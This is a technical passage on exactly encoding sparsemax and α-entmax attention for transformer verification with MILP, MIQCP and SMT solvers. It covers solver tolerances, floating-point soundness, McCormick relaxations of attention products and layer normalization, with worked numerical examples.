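No published transformer verifier appears to use the threshold encoding in exactly this form, but it differs only slightly from published work. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) put sparsemax into an integer program two years before Liao and colleagues did so for transformers. The goal was to bound how much a bidder could gain by lying about an item's value in an auction run by a neural network. The original network used softmax to divide each item among the bidders. The paper replaced softmax with sparsemax and added the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the projection to the program as constraints, rather than encoding an algorithm.

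All of these conditions are linear except complementary slackness, which requires a weight or its multiplier to be zero. Curry and colleagues expressed it with special ordered sets of type 1 (SOS1 constraints), which allow at most one member of a set to be non-zero. The modeler doesn't have to supply a big-M constant. *Sparse Convex Optimization Toolkit* (2022) explains that the solver either branches on the set directly or converts it to big-M constraints when it can find strong bounds. On Curry and colleagues' auction networks, the allocations, payments and utilities from the integer program differed from those of the actual network by about 10⁻⁶.

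The threshold encoding follows from the same conditions. Since pᵢ − zᵢ + τ − μᵢ = 0, the multiplier μᵢ equals pᵢ − zᵢ + τ, and requiring μᵢ ≥ 0 gives pᵢ ≥ zᵢ − τ. Complementary slackness becomes pᵢ ≤ bᵢ and μᵢ ≤ Mᵢ·(1 − bᵢ). Substituting for μᵢ in the second inequality eliminates μᵢ and gives the encoding's fourth constraint.

Curry and colleagues also require pᵢ ≤ 1 explicitly, which adds a second multiplier and a second complementarity condition for every weight. This constraint is redundant because non-negative weights that sum to one can't exceed 1. It also makes the multiplier for the sum constraint non-unique when one token takes all the weight, although the weights remain unique.

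Researchers in control theory have encoded other projections in the same way. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) treats a controller whose output is projected onto a set of safe commands, and uses the big-M method to convert the projection's optimality conditions to mixed-integer linear constraints. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) covers the wider class of layers, including sparsemax, that solve a quadratic program whose data depend on the input.

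Ranjan, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, use exact encodings to find the worst case of optimization algorithms after a fixed number of steps. The algorithms they study project onto boxes and onto the set of non-negative vectors, where each coordinate can be treated separately. The simplex constrains the sum of the coordinates, so its encoding needs the shared variable τ. They also derive the tightest possible linear relaxations for several one-dimensional functions, including the ReLU. Since each sparsemax weight is a ReLU of zᵢ − τ, such relaxations could also strengthen the threshold encoding.

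### Comparing the sizes

The sorting encoding needs n² zero-one variables for the ranks and n for the support. The threshold encoding needs n in total.

| Tokens in the row | Sorting encoding | Threshold encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 10 | 110 | 10 |
| 128 | 16,512 | 128 |

The count for sorting covers only the computation of τ. Computing the weights max(0, zᵢ − τ) from it takes one more ReLU per token. These ReLUs and the linear constraint that the weights sum to one make up the threshold encoding. Together they already determine τ, so sorting the scores is unnecessary.

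The sorting encoding also makes distinctions that don't affect the result. Swapping the ranks of two tokens inside the support changes neither τ nor any weight, but the encoding represents the two rankings with different switches. Ten scores can be in 3,628,800 different orders, each with a support of 1 to 10 tokens, so there are about 36 million combinations of ranking and support size for only 1,023 different supports.

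The model that Liao and colleagues verified has one layer with two attention heads and takes ten tokens as input, so it normalizes 20 rows of ten scores. At 110 zero-one variables per row, sparsemax accounts for 2,200 of the roughly 2,500 variables in their problem. The threshold encoding would need 200 for the same rows. The problem also has about 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic ones. Most of the products in the quadratic constraints come from attention itself, so much of the difficulty would remain with a smaller sparsemax encoding.

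Fewer zero-one variables do not guarantee a faster solution, since solving time also depends on how tight the relaxation is and how the solver branches. The threshold encoding defines τ implicitly, so it suits general solvers, which accept any set of linear constraints, better than verification tools that require each variable to be computed from earlier ones.

### The same constraints in an SMT solver

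An SMT solver accepts "or" directly, so it needs neither zero-one variables nor big-M constants. For each token, the condition is

(zᵢ ≤ τ and pᵢ = 0) or (zᵢ ≥ τ and pᵢ = zᵢ − τ),

and the weights must again sum to one. Every part is a linear equation or inequality, so the whole formula belongs to linear real arithmetic, which SMT solvers can decide completely. Somani lists thresholding, maximum and finite choices between linear regions among the operations that fit this theory. The formula needs no bounds on the scores, although bounds still help a solver discard cases.

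To prove that the first token always gets some weight in the example region, the solver adds the opposite claim, p₁ = 0, and looks for a solution. If p₁ is zero, then z₁ is at most τ, and since z₁ is at least 0.8, so is τ. The third score never exceeds 0.5, so p₃ is zero. The second score never exceeds 1.3, so p₂ is at most 0.5. The weights then sum to at most 0.5, but they must sum to one. No solution exists, so the first token gets some weight for every input in the region. An MILP solver could prove the same claim by minimizing p₁ over the region and finding that the minimum, 0.25, is positive.

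Both forms are exact for sparsemax alone. The products elsewhere in attention still fall outside linear arithmetic.

### The excluded band of inputs

The constant η makes the sorting encoding slightly inexact. If 0 < ρₖ < η, then ζₖ cannot be 0 because ρₖ is positive, and it cannot be 1 because ρₖ is below η. The encoding has no solution for such an input, so the solver never checks it.

With scores of 1.2, 0.9 and t, the third margin is ρ₃ = 2t − 1.1, so when η is 10⁻⁶ the encoding excludes every t strictly between 0.55 and 0.5500005. In general, if the support has m tokens, ρₘ is m times the smallest positive weight, so the encoding excludes inputs whose smallest positive weight is less than η/m. A verifier that finds no counterexample has proved nothing about these inputs. This matters only if every counterexample is among them, which is unlikely, but a complete method should not depend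 on that.

Liao and colleagues introduced η because a token is in the support only if its margin is strictly greater than zero. Solvers can't represent strict inequalities directly, so encodings usually add a small gap. Sparsemax doesn't need one, because τ and the weights are the same whether or not a token exactly at the threshold counts as part of the support. With η set to zero, the solver can choose either value of ζₖ at the boundary without changing the result.

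The threshold encoding has no gap because both values of a score's binary variable give the same weights when the score equals the threshold. With scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.55, the threshold is 0.55, and both b₃ = 0 and b₃ = 1 give the weights (0.65, 0.35, 0). Somani's verifier relies on a similar fact for its piecewise-linear activation function. The two linear pieces agree when the input is exactly zero, so the certificate may record either one.

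### Solver tolerances and rounding

An exact formulation does not guarantee an exact proof, because most MILP solvers compute in floating-point arithmetic and accept small violations. Liao and colleagues used Gurobi, which by default lets a solution violate a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶ and accepts an integer variable's value if it is within 10⁻⁵ of a whole number, according to its documentation page *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. The constraint tolerance is as large as the η that Liao and colleagues suggest, so at default settings the solver may accept points inside the band that η is meant to exclude.

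The whole-number tolerance makes large constants risky. Gurobi gives the example x ≤ 10⁶·y, where y is a zero-one variable that should force x to zero when it is off. The solver accepts y = 0.0000099999 as zero, yet this value allows x to reach 9.999. If the modeler knows that x never exceeds 1,000 and uses 1,000 as the constant, the same y allows x to reach only 0.01.

In the threshold encoding, the solver accepts a switch value of 0.99999 as 1, which lets pᵢ exceed zᵢ − τ by up to Mᵢ × 10⁻⁵. With M₃ = 1.25, the excess is at most 0.0000125. With a constant of one million, it could reach 10, and the constraint would have no effect. Gurobi recommends making the constants as small as possible and suggests SOS or indicator constraints where no good bound exists. An indicator constraint gives the solver a rule to enforce, such as "if b = 0, then p = 0". Both types can be more accurate but often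 take longer to solve.

A solver's tolerances can produce contradictory answers when a property is very close to failing. Gurobi gives the example of the constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 10⁻¹⁰, which a solver may report as either solvable or unsolvable. A robustness proof in such a case is therefore unreliable, even if the encoding is exact.

*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) rechecked the decisions of SCIP, an academic solver, in exact rational arithmetic. The overwhelming majority were correct, even on a set of problems chosen for their numerical difficulty. But sometimes the solver accepted a solution that slightly violated the constraints and used it to discard branches that it should have kept. Tightening the tolerance only partly solved the problem.

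This may be good enough for ordinary planning problems, but a verifier has to be right about the worst input in a region, and an attacker can search for its mistakes. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents an efficient search for inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network, and shows that neglected rounding errors make such claims exploitable in practice.

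Exact rational arithmetic removes the solver's tolerances. A network's stored floating-point weights are all fractions, so they convert to rational numbers without error, and SMT solvers for linear real arithmetic can compute with them directly. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) introduced an exact mode for MILPs. It uses floating-point operations with safe rounding wherever possible, because exact fractions are slower to compute with, and writes a certificate that a separate program can check. The mode accepts only linear constraints. The threshold encoding is already linear, but the sorting encoding becomes linear only after big-M constraints replace its products.

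Even then, a proof in exact arithmetic covers the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed network rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers which prove properties of the full-precision model are checking the wrong object. Floating-point results can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding, whereas 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 1 gives 1. Somani says his own proofs likewise apply to the exported exact version of a model and not to its floating-point execution. When he compared the two versions of his largest verified circuit, their outputs differed by at most about 10⁻⁸.

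In sparsemax, a rounding error of δ in the computed threshold τ changes each weight by at most δ, because max(0, zᵢ − τ) never changes by more than τ does. However, if a token's score is very close to τ, its weight may be exactly zero in the proof but a tiny positive number in the running model.

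## Entmax and which of its members can be encoded exactly

The encodings above work because sparsemax is piecewise linear. Sparsemax belongs to α-entmax, a family of normalizations that contains softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. Every member with α above 1 can give a weight of exactly zero, but for rows of three or more tokens, sparsemax is the only continuous member that is piecewise linear. The other continuous members are curved, so a solver needs squares, higher powers or exponentials to represent them.

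### From entropies to weights

An entropy measures how evenly weight is spread over the tokens. It is zero when one token has all the weight and largest when all weights are equal. Peters and colleagues define α-entmax as a compromise between high scores and even weights. It returns the point p of the probability simplex that maximizes

p₁z₁ + … + pₙzₙ + H_α(p),

where H_α is an entropy that the physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed in 1988:

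H_α(p) = [(p₁ − p₁^α) + … + (pₙ − pₙ^α)] / (α(α − 1))

At α = 1 the formula gives 0/0, but its limit as α approaches 1 is the Shannon entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ). In *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses*, Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2018) used these entropies to build loss functions for classifiers. Peters and colleagues later named the resulting normalization and applied it to attention.

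With the Shannon entropy, setting the derivative for each token to zero gives log pᵢ = zᵢ plus a constant shared by the whole row. The weights are therefore proportional to exp(zᵢ), which is softmax. At α = 2 the Tsallis entropy becomes the Gini entropy, (1 − p₁² − … − pₙ²)/2. The quantity to maximize is then a constant minus half the squared distance between p and z, so the maximum is at the point of the simplex nearest to z, which is sparsemax.

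For any α above 1, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions differ from those of sparsemax in one term:

pᵢ^(α−1)/(α − 1) − zᵢ + λ − μᵢ = 0

Here λ is the multiplier for the sum (with a constant absorbed into it) and μᵢ is the multiplier for pᵢ ≥ 0. A token with positive weight has μᵢ = 0, so pᵢ^(α−1) = (α − 1)(zᵢ − λ). A token with zero weight has a score of at most λ. Writing τ for (α − 1)λ gives the closed form

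pᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ)^(1/(α−1)).

The threshold τ now applies to the scaled score (α − 1)zᵢ, so a token gets zero weight when its score is at most τ/(α − 1). As with sparsemax, only one value of τ makes the weights sum to one.

Entmax approaches softmax as α falls to 1. Substituting τ = (α − 1)c − 1 into the closed form gives the weight max(0, 1 + (α − 1)(zᵢ − c))^(1/(α−1)), which tends to exp(zᵢ − c). The exponent 1/(α−1) is 10 at α = 1.1 and 20 at α = 1.05.

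### How far behind a token must fall

Blondel and colleagues attribute the zeros in entmax's output to the slope of the entropy where a weight is zero. For Shannon entropy that slope is infinite, so giving a token a small enough weight always adds more entropy than it loses in score, however low the score. For α above 1 the slope is finite, 1/(α(α − 1)), so a token with a low enough score gets a weight of exactly zero.

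The same reasoning shows when one token gets all the weight. The slope of the entropy at a weight of 1 is −1/α, so moving a little weight from the top token to another gains entropy at the rate 1/(α(α − 1)) + 1/α = 1/(α − 1). It also loses score at a rate equal to the gap between the two scores. The top token therefore keeps all the weight exactly when its score exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1/(α − 1). This threshold is 1 for sparsemax, 2 at α = 1.5 and 10 at α = 1.1, and no finite lead is enough for softmax.

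When several tokens tie for the top score, the required lead is smaller. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, consider k tokens tied for the top score, with all other tokens sharing one lower score. The k tokens share all the weight once their lead reaches k^(−(α−1))/(α − 1). At α = 1.5, four tied tokens need a lead of 1, while a single top token needs 2. The required lead doesn't depend on the number of lower-scoring tokens, whereas softmax needs a lead that grows with the logarithm of that number to keep a fixed share of the weight on the top tokens.

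### Finding the threshold

At α = 1.5 the closed form is pᵢ = max(0, zᵢ/2 − τ)². If the support consists of the k highest-scoring tokens, the squares of their differences zᵢ/2 − τ must sum to 1. That is a quadratic equation in τ. Let M be the mean of the k halved scores and S the sum of their squared deviations from M. The two roots are M plus or minus √((1 − S)/k). The larger root can't be the threshold, because it would be at or above the mean and so would exclude at least one token that is supposed to be in the support. The candidate is therefore

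τ = M − √((1 − S)/k).

Peters and colleagues sort the scores and compute this candidate for k = 1, 2, and so on. They stop when the next halved score is at or below the candidate and the k-th is at or above it. If S exceeds 1, the equation has no real solution, and the support can't be that large. For the scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1), the halved scores are 0.6, 0.45 and 0.05:

| k | M | S | Candidate τ | Next halved score |
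|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.45, above the candidate |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.011 | −0.178 | 0.05, above the candidate |
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.162 | −0.162 | none |

With τ ≈ −0.162, the differences are about 0.762, 0.612 and 0.212, and squaring them gives weights of about (0.581, 0.374, 0.045). The third token, which gets zero weight under sparsemax, gets 4.5% under 1.5-entmax. Its score would have to fall from 0.1 to about −0.36 for 1.5-entmax to give it zero weight too.

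For other values of α, the equation for τ generally has no convenient solution. *ADASPLASH-2* (Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), which presents a faster GPU method for entmax attention, lists exact sorting-based algorithms only for α = 1.5 and α = 2. The general method is bisection. After the scores are scaled by α − 1, τ lies between the top scaled score minus 1 and the top scaled score minus n^(1−α). Each step computes the weights at the interval's midpoint, then keeps the lower half if they sum to less than 1 and the upper half otherwise. In the example at α = 1.5, the interval initially runs from −0.4 to 0.023. The weights at the midpoint, −0.189, sum to 1.087, so τ lies above it. Twenty steps locate τ to within a millionth, and dividing the weights by their sum then makes them sum to one.

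An exact encoding needs no formula for τ, because the solver can treat τ as an unknown, as in the threshold encoding for sparsemax. Bisection only approximates τ, so a deployed model that uses it runs code that differs slightly from the entmax function in the proof.

### Slopes that depend on the weights

The Jacobian of α-entmax has the same form as that of sparsemax:

diag(s) − s·sᵀ / (s₁ + … + sₙ), with sᵢ = pᵢ^(2−α) in the support and sᵢ = 0 outside it.

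At α = 2, every sᵢ in the support is 1, which gives the sparsemax Jacobian. At α = 1, sᵢ = pᵢ, which gives the softmax Jacobian. At α = 1.5, sᵢ = √pᵢ, and raising the first score in the example by a small δ changes the three weights by about 0.40δ, −0.29δ and −0.10δ, compared with 0.5δ, −0.5δ and 0 for sparsemax.

Sparsemax is the only member of the entmax family whose slopes depend only on the support. For the other members, the slopes change with the weights even when the support is fixed, so a verifier can only bound them within a range. For α below 2, a token also enters the support with a slope of zero, so the curve has no corner there, and this smoothness makes it difficult for a solver to handle.

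### The constraints each member needs

Let rᵢ = max(0, (α − 1)zᵢ − τ), so that pᵢ = rᵢ^(1/(α−1)). Each rᵢ is a ReLU with an unknown threshold τ, and the big-M constraints of the previous section encode it with one zero-one variable per token. The members differ only in the power that turns rᵢ into pᵢ.

| α | Lead at which one token takes all | Weights for (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) | Relation between weight and rᵢ | Hardest constraint |
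|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | none | 0.482, 0.357, 0.161 | pᵢ = exp(zᵢ − c), no rᵢ | exponential |
| 4/3 | 3 | 0.543, 0.367, 0.091 | pᵢ = rᵢ³ | cubic |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.581, 0.374, 0.045 | pᵢ = rᵢ² | quadratic |
| 2 (sparsemax) | 1 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 | pᵢ = rᵢ | linear |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | pᵢ² = rᵢ | quadratic |
| 1 + m/k, for whole numbers m and k | k/m | depends on α | pᵢᵐ = rᵢᵏ | polynomial |

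For α = 1.5, the full encoding of a row is

rᵢ ≥ 0 and rᵢ ≥ zᵢ/2 − τ
rᵢ ≤ bᵢ and rᵢ ≤ zᵢ/2 − τ + Mᵢ·(1 − bᵢ)
pᵢ = rᵢ²
p₁ + … + pₙ = 1

with each bᵢ equal to 0 or 1. The wrong root of the quadratic equation can't slip in, because rᵢ is never negative.

This encoding sometimes needs fewer switches than the one for sparsemax. Suppose again that each example score can move by up to 0.4. The threshold is largest when every score is at its upper bound, where τ ≈ 0.038. The halved lower bounds of the top two scores, 0.4 and 0.25, both exceed this threshold, so these tokens are always in the support and their switches can be fixed at 1. Only the third token needs a switch, with M₃ = 0.19. The sparsemax encoding had positive constants for all three tokens. However, the solver has to handle three curves with this encoding.

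An MIQCP can express the constraint pᵢ = rᵢ², and a transformer verifier already needs an MIQCP for the products inside attention. An MIQCP can also express a cubic by adding a variable qᵢ = rᵢ² and requiring pᵢ = qᵢ·rᵢ, and longer chains of products reach any fixed whole-number power. In principle, an MIQCP can therefore encode every member with rational α, but each product adds another curve or curved surface for the solver to enclose.

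A solver typically encloses the parabola between straight lines and splits the range of rᵢ into smaller intervals. On an interval of width w, the line joining the endpoints lies up to w²/4 above the curve. Each halving of the interval cuts this error to a quarter, but no number of halvings removes it. An MIQCP solver can therefore solve most 1.5-entmax problems only to within a tolerance, even though the constraints are exact.

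Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers built from polynomial equations and inequalities. Exact verification is therefore decidable for a network with rational α whose other operations are polynomial, although the worst-case running time grows too steeply for this to help much with large networks. Nobody has proved decidability unconditionally for the exponential constraints of softmax, which has as a special case the sigmoid that Isac and colleagues studied.

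### Why only sparsemax is piecewise linear

Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, describe sparsemax as piecewise linear and note that for other values of α "the exponent induces curvature". The exponent alone doesn't determine whether the function is curved, because τ also varies with the scores and can cancel the curvature, as it does with two tokens and α = 3.

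Gonçalves and colleagues prove that, for α strictly between 1 and 2, the slopes of α-entmax change continuously with the scores, which rules out any such cancellation. A piecewise-linear function with continuous slopes has the same slope on every piece, so it is a single linear function. A linear function that stays between 0 and 1 for all scores must be constant, and attention weights are not constant.

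For α above 2, consider the scores (t, 0, 0). Let q be the weight of each of the two tied tokens, so the first token has weight 1 − 2q. While all three weights are positive, the closed form gives

(1 − 2q)^(α−1) − q^(α−1) = (α − 1)t.

The weights can be linear in t only if the left side is linear in q, which happens only at α = 2. At α = 3, the first weight is (2√(1 + 6t) − 1)/3, which equals 0.333 at t = 0, 0.721 at t = 0.25 and 1 at t = 0.5. A straight line between the endpoints would give 0.667 at t = 0.25. Adding tokens with very low scores does not change these weights, so the result also holds for longer rows.

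With only two tokens, whose scores are t and 0, the first token's weight p satisfies p^(α−1) − (1 − p)^(α−1) = (α − 1)t. At α = 3 the squares cancel, leaving 2p − 1 = 2t, so p is t + 1/2 for t between −1/2 and 1/2, 0 below that range and 1 above it. This is sparsemax applied to doubled scores. At α = 1.5, p is 1/2 + t√(8 − t²)/8 for t between −2 and 2. The exception at α = 3 is of little use in a transformer, where most attention rows have more than two tokens.

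As α goes to infinity, entmax puts all its weight on the top-scoring token, so the limit is piecewise constant for rows of any length. The limit is discontinuous where two tokens tie for the top score.

### Learning a separate α for each head

Correia and colleagues learn a separate α for each attention head. They set α = 1 + sigmoid(a), which lies strictly between 1 and 2, and train a together with the model's other parameters, using a formula they derive for how the attention weights change with α. In the example at α = 1.5, raising α by 0.01 moves about 0.003 of the attention weight from the third token to the other two.

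The translation models had 6 layers, with 8 heads per layer for each of three kinds of attention, so each model learned 144 values of α. Most values fell early in training, towards softmax (α = 1), and some rose again after about a thousand steps. In the English–German model, the α values in the encoder, which reads the source sentence, ended in two groups, one close to 2 and the other between 1 and 1.5. The values in the decoder, whose heads attend to the translation so far or to the source sentence, formed a single group for each kind of attention. One head that linked question words to the question mark settled at α = 1.05. Two heads that mostly attended to the previous token settled at 1.18 and 1.91.

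None of these values is easy for a solver to handle. Even the sparsest heads use a slightly curved function, because the sigmoid never reaches 1. If α is exactly 1.18, then 1/(α − 1) is 50/9 and the constraint is pᵢ⁹ = rᵢ⁵⁰. At 1.91 it is pᵢ⁹¹ = rᵢ¹⁰⁰. Real learned values have more digits. If the model stores α as a single-precision number, α − 1 is a whole number divided by 2²³, and unless the fraction simplifies, the constraint contains rᵢ to the power 8,388,608. The power can instead be written with a logarithm and an exponential, but replacing softmax was meant to remove those functions. A model with 144 different exponents needs such a constraint for every token that each head attends to.

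Rounding every α to 2 makes all the heads piecewise linear, but it also changes the network. For a head at α = 1.91, the change can be small. On the example scores, the weights move from about (0.641, 0.359, 0) to (0.65, 0.35, 0). For a head at α = 1.05, the third token's weight falls from about 0.15 to zero. Later layers can amplify even small changes, so a proof about the rounded model is useful only if that model is the one deployed. That model's accuracy then needs measuring again, and it may need further training.

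Line segments have the same problem in a milder form. Replacing rᵢ² with ten equal segments between 0 and 1 gives an error of at most 0.0025 in each square before τ adjusts to restore the sum, and adds about ten zero-one variables per token, or 100 for a row of ten. An MILP solver can then verify the segmented model completely, but not the entmax model. A band around the curve gives valid proofs for the entmax model, but, as with softmax, a failed proof attempt is inconclusive. With ten segments, the band is at most 0.005 wide if lines joining the segment endpoints bound the curve from above and tangents bound it from below.

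A model can use α = 2 in every head and still have heads that differ in sparsity, because the learned query and key matrices set the scale of the scores. Halving the scores before sparsemax, for instance, means that one token needs a lead of 2 instead of 1 to receive all the weight, which is the same lead that 1.5-entmax requires. On the example, halving gives about (0.567, 0.417, 0.017), so the third token regains a small weight. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so a fixed scale for each head makes the encoding no harder.

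The scale has to be fixed after training, though. Vasylenko and colleagues learn a scale for each head that also depends on the row length and the attending token. This scale passes through curved functions and then multiplies scores that also vary with the input, so even with sparsemax, such a head would no longer have an exact piecewise-linear map from scores to weights.

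## The parts of a sparsemax transformer that remain nonlinear

An MILP can encode sparsemax, but a transformer also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. In self-attention, all of these factors vary with the input, so their products are bilinear terms, which an MILP can't express. Most transformers also contain layer normalization, which divides by a standard deviation.

### Counting the products

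In an attention head with n tokens and queries, keys and values of length d, each score is a scaled inner product of a query and a key, so it contains d products. The n² scores together contain n²d products. Each of the d output coordinates for a token is a sum of n products of a weight and a value, so the outputs for all n tokens contain another n²d. Each head in the model that Liao and colleagues verified has n = 10 and d = 4, so its scores and outputs contain 400 products each.

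In the language model GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so a ten-token prompt has 55 pairs instead of 100. The small version has 144 heads with d = 64, so each head contains 55 × 64 × 2 = 7,040 products for this prompt, and the whole model contains about a million. Somani found that direct encodings of circuits (parts of a network that carry out one task) from a sparsemax model of this size were intractable because of these products.

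### The McCormick inequalities

Solvers treat a product much as they treat a curve, by enclosing it between flat surfaces. Let w = u·v, where u lies between u_L and u_U and v lies between v_L and v_U. The differences u − u_L and v − v_L are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying it out and writing w for u·v gives a linear inequality. The other three pairs of differences give three more:

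w ≥ u_L·v + v_L·u − u_L·v_L
w ≥ u_U·v + v_U·u − u_U·v_U
w ≤ u_U·v + v_L·u − u_U·v_L
w ≤ u_L·v + v_U·u − u_L·v_U

These are the McCormick inequalities, which date from 1976. *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) notes that no convex relaxation over the same intervals is tighter.

The largest error is the width of u's interval times the width of v's interval, divided by 4. *Learning to Design Convex Relaxations for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) gives a short proof. Let s and t be the positions of u and v within their intervals, as fractions of the widths. After rescaling, the true product is st, and the inequalities allow any value between max(0, s + t − 1) and min(s, t). If s ≤ t, the overestimate is at most s − st = s(1 − t) ≤ s(1 − s) ≤ 1/4. The case t ≤ s is symmetric. The underestimate is at most st when s + t ≤ 1 and (1 − s)(1 − t) otherwise, and neither exceeds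 1/4. Multiplying by the two widths undoes the rescaling. The error is largest when both variables are at their midpoints, and zero if either interval has width zero.

Tight bounds on the weights therefore matter. Liao and colleagues bound a weight by running sparsemax twice, once with that token's score at its lowest and all the others at their highest, and once the other way round. This works because raising a token's score never lowers that token's weight or raises another's. Suppose again that the scores (1.2, 0.9, 0.1) can each move by up to 0.4. The first weight is smallest at the scores (0.8, 1.3, 0.5), where it is 0.25, and largest at (1.6, 0.5, −0.3), where it is 1. If the first token's value lies between 1 and 3, the largest error in the product of the weight and the value is 0.75 × 2 / 4 = 0.375. At a weight of 0.625 and a value of 2, the true product is 1.25, and the inequalities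 allow anything from 0.875 to 1.625. In the experiments of Liao and colleagues, the interval for a weight was usually about a tenth of the full range from 0 to 1, which reduces the largest error by the same factor.

When each product of a weight and a value is relaxed separately, the errors add up. Suppose ten tokens have weights and values that can lie between 0 and 1. If every weight and every value is 0.1, the head outputs 0.1. The McCormick inequalities allow each product to be as large as 0.1, although its true value is 0.01, so the relaxed problem allows an output of 1.

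### Branching on continuous variables

The solver reduces the error by splitting a continuous variable's interval in two and writing new McCormick inequalities for each half. Halving one factor's interval halves the largest error, and halving both cuts it to a quarter.

For example, let u = x and v = 1 − x, with x between 0 and 0.9. The true maximum of uv is 0.25, at x = 0.5, but the McCormick inequalities give an upper bound of 0.45. To prove that the product stays below 0.3, the solver splits the interval at x = 0.45. The bound is then 0.2475 on the left half and 0.27 on the right half, which completes the proof. Repeatedly halving the interval that contains 0.5 tightens the bound further, to about 0.259, then 0.253, and so on.

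For an interval from a to b that contains 0.5, the bound is 0.25 + (0.5 − a)(b − 0.5). It equals 0.25 only if 0.5 is an endpoint, and repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 0.9 never produces that endpoint. A solver that splits this way could therefore never prove the true statement that the product is at most 0.25.

Replacing softmax with sparsemax removes one curved function, but a product is still curved on every box in which both factors vary. Sparsemax transformers therefore need the same kind of splitting as softmax transformers. One practical advantage is that solvers accept the remaining quadratic constraints directly. Gurobi has supported nonconvex quadratic constraints since version 9.0, and Liao and colleagues used version 9.5.

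### What "exact" means for a program with products

According to Gurobi's manual, its algorithms explore the entire search space, whereas many other solvers for nonconvex quadratic programs find only local optima. In *Question on global optimality certification for nonconvex MIQCP (bilinear terms + binaries)*, Liu asked whether a result that Gurobi reports as optimal for such a program is certified as globally optimal. Gurobi's support staff answered that it is, within the solver's tolerances, and advised giving every variable in a product finite bounds that are as tight as possible. Gurobi's constraint tolerance, *FeasibilityTol*, can be set as low as 10⁻⁹ but not to zero.

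The tolerance affects counterexamples more than proofs. The McCormick region contains every true product, so if the relaxed problem has no solution in any box, the network has no counterexample, apart from the rounding errors that also affect an MILP solver. A counterexample from the solver may not be real, because the solver accepts a point once w is close enough to u·v. Running the network on that input shows whether it violates the property. If it doesn't, the property either holds or fails by a margin too small for the solver to resolve.

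Exact rational arithmetic can remove the tolerances from an MILP, but in general it can't do so when variables are multiplied together. For example, the constraints w = u·u and w = 2 require u = ±√2, which is irrational. An MIQCP verifier is therefore complete only for properties that hold or fail by a clear margin, and only if it has enough time.

Under a time limit, Liao and colleagues' verifier can find the nearest counterexample, find one that may not be the nearest, prove that none exists within the region, or reach no verdict. If it reaches no verdict, it still reports a distance within which it has ruled out counterexamples.

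### When the products disappear

When a perturbed query attends to tokens whose keys and values are fixed, each score is a sum of query coordinates multiplied by constants, so it is linear in the query. Each output coordinate is a sum of attention weights multiplied by constant values, so it is linear in the weights. Sparsemax is the only nonlinear step between the query and the output, and the threshold encoding represents it with n zero-one variables. If the query depends on the input through linear layers and ReLUs, the whole problem is an exact MILP. Cross-attention from a translation model's output to the source sentence has this form if the source sentence is fixed.

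In self-attention, a perturbed token also supplies a key and a value, so some products of two varying quantities remain. Liao and colleagues perturbed only the last of ten tokens. In a one-layer network, the only score with two varying factors is the last token's score with itself, which contains d = 4 products. Each of the ten output rows also multiplies a varying weight by the last token's varying value, which adds 40 products. An encoding that treats the other nine tokens as constants therefore needs 44 products per head instead of 800. This reduction would not extend to a second layer, because every token entering it depends on the perturbed one.

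A head with d = 1 illustrates the effect of each varying factor. Let the query x range from 0.8 to 1.2, the keys be 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and the values be 10, 0 and −10. The support is {1, 2} throughout this range, and the first weight is (1 + 0.3x)/2.

| What varies with x | Output |
|---|---|
| the query | 5 + 1.5x |
| the query and the first value, now 10x | 5x + 1.5x² |
| the query, the first value and the first key, now 1.2x | 5x − 4.5x² + 6x³ |

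With a fixed support, a self-attention layer is a polynomial of degree up to 3 in its input, so two layers can reach degree 9 and three layers degree 27. A solver introduces a new variable for each product instead of expanding these polynomials, but its errors still pass from one layer to the next.

The products of weights and values also disappear when a single token s is the entire support of a row for every input in the region. Its weight is then always 1 and the others are 0, so the output is vₛ. The McCormick inequalities give the same result, since they force w = v when the weight is fixed at 1. To prove that the support is always {s}, a verifier only needs to show that the score of token s exceeds every other token's score by at least 1 throughout the region, and loose bounds on the scores may be enough. Nothing else in the network uses that row's scores, so the products that compute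 them can be removed too. For n = 10 and d = 4, this removes 80 products for each such row.

Somani removes the products in the scores differently, by replacing the learned query-key scoring of selected heads with a fixed symbolic rule.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization keeps the vectors inside a network at a steady scale, which helps training. For a vector v with D coordinates, mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

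yᵢ = wᵢ·(vᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ,

where wᵢ and bᵢ are learned constants. A solver can express the division as a product by introducing a variable tᵢ and requiring tᵢ·σ = vᵢ − μ. The square root becomes σ ≥ 0 together with an equation for σ². The constraints are quadratic, so an MIQCP can hold them, but the bounds they produce are poor.

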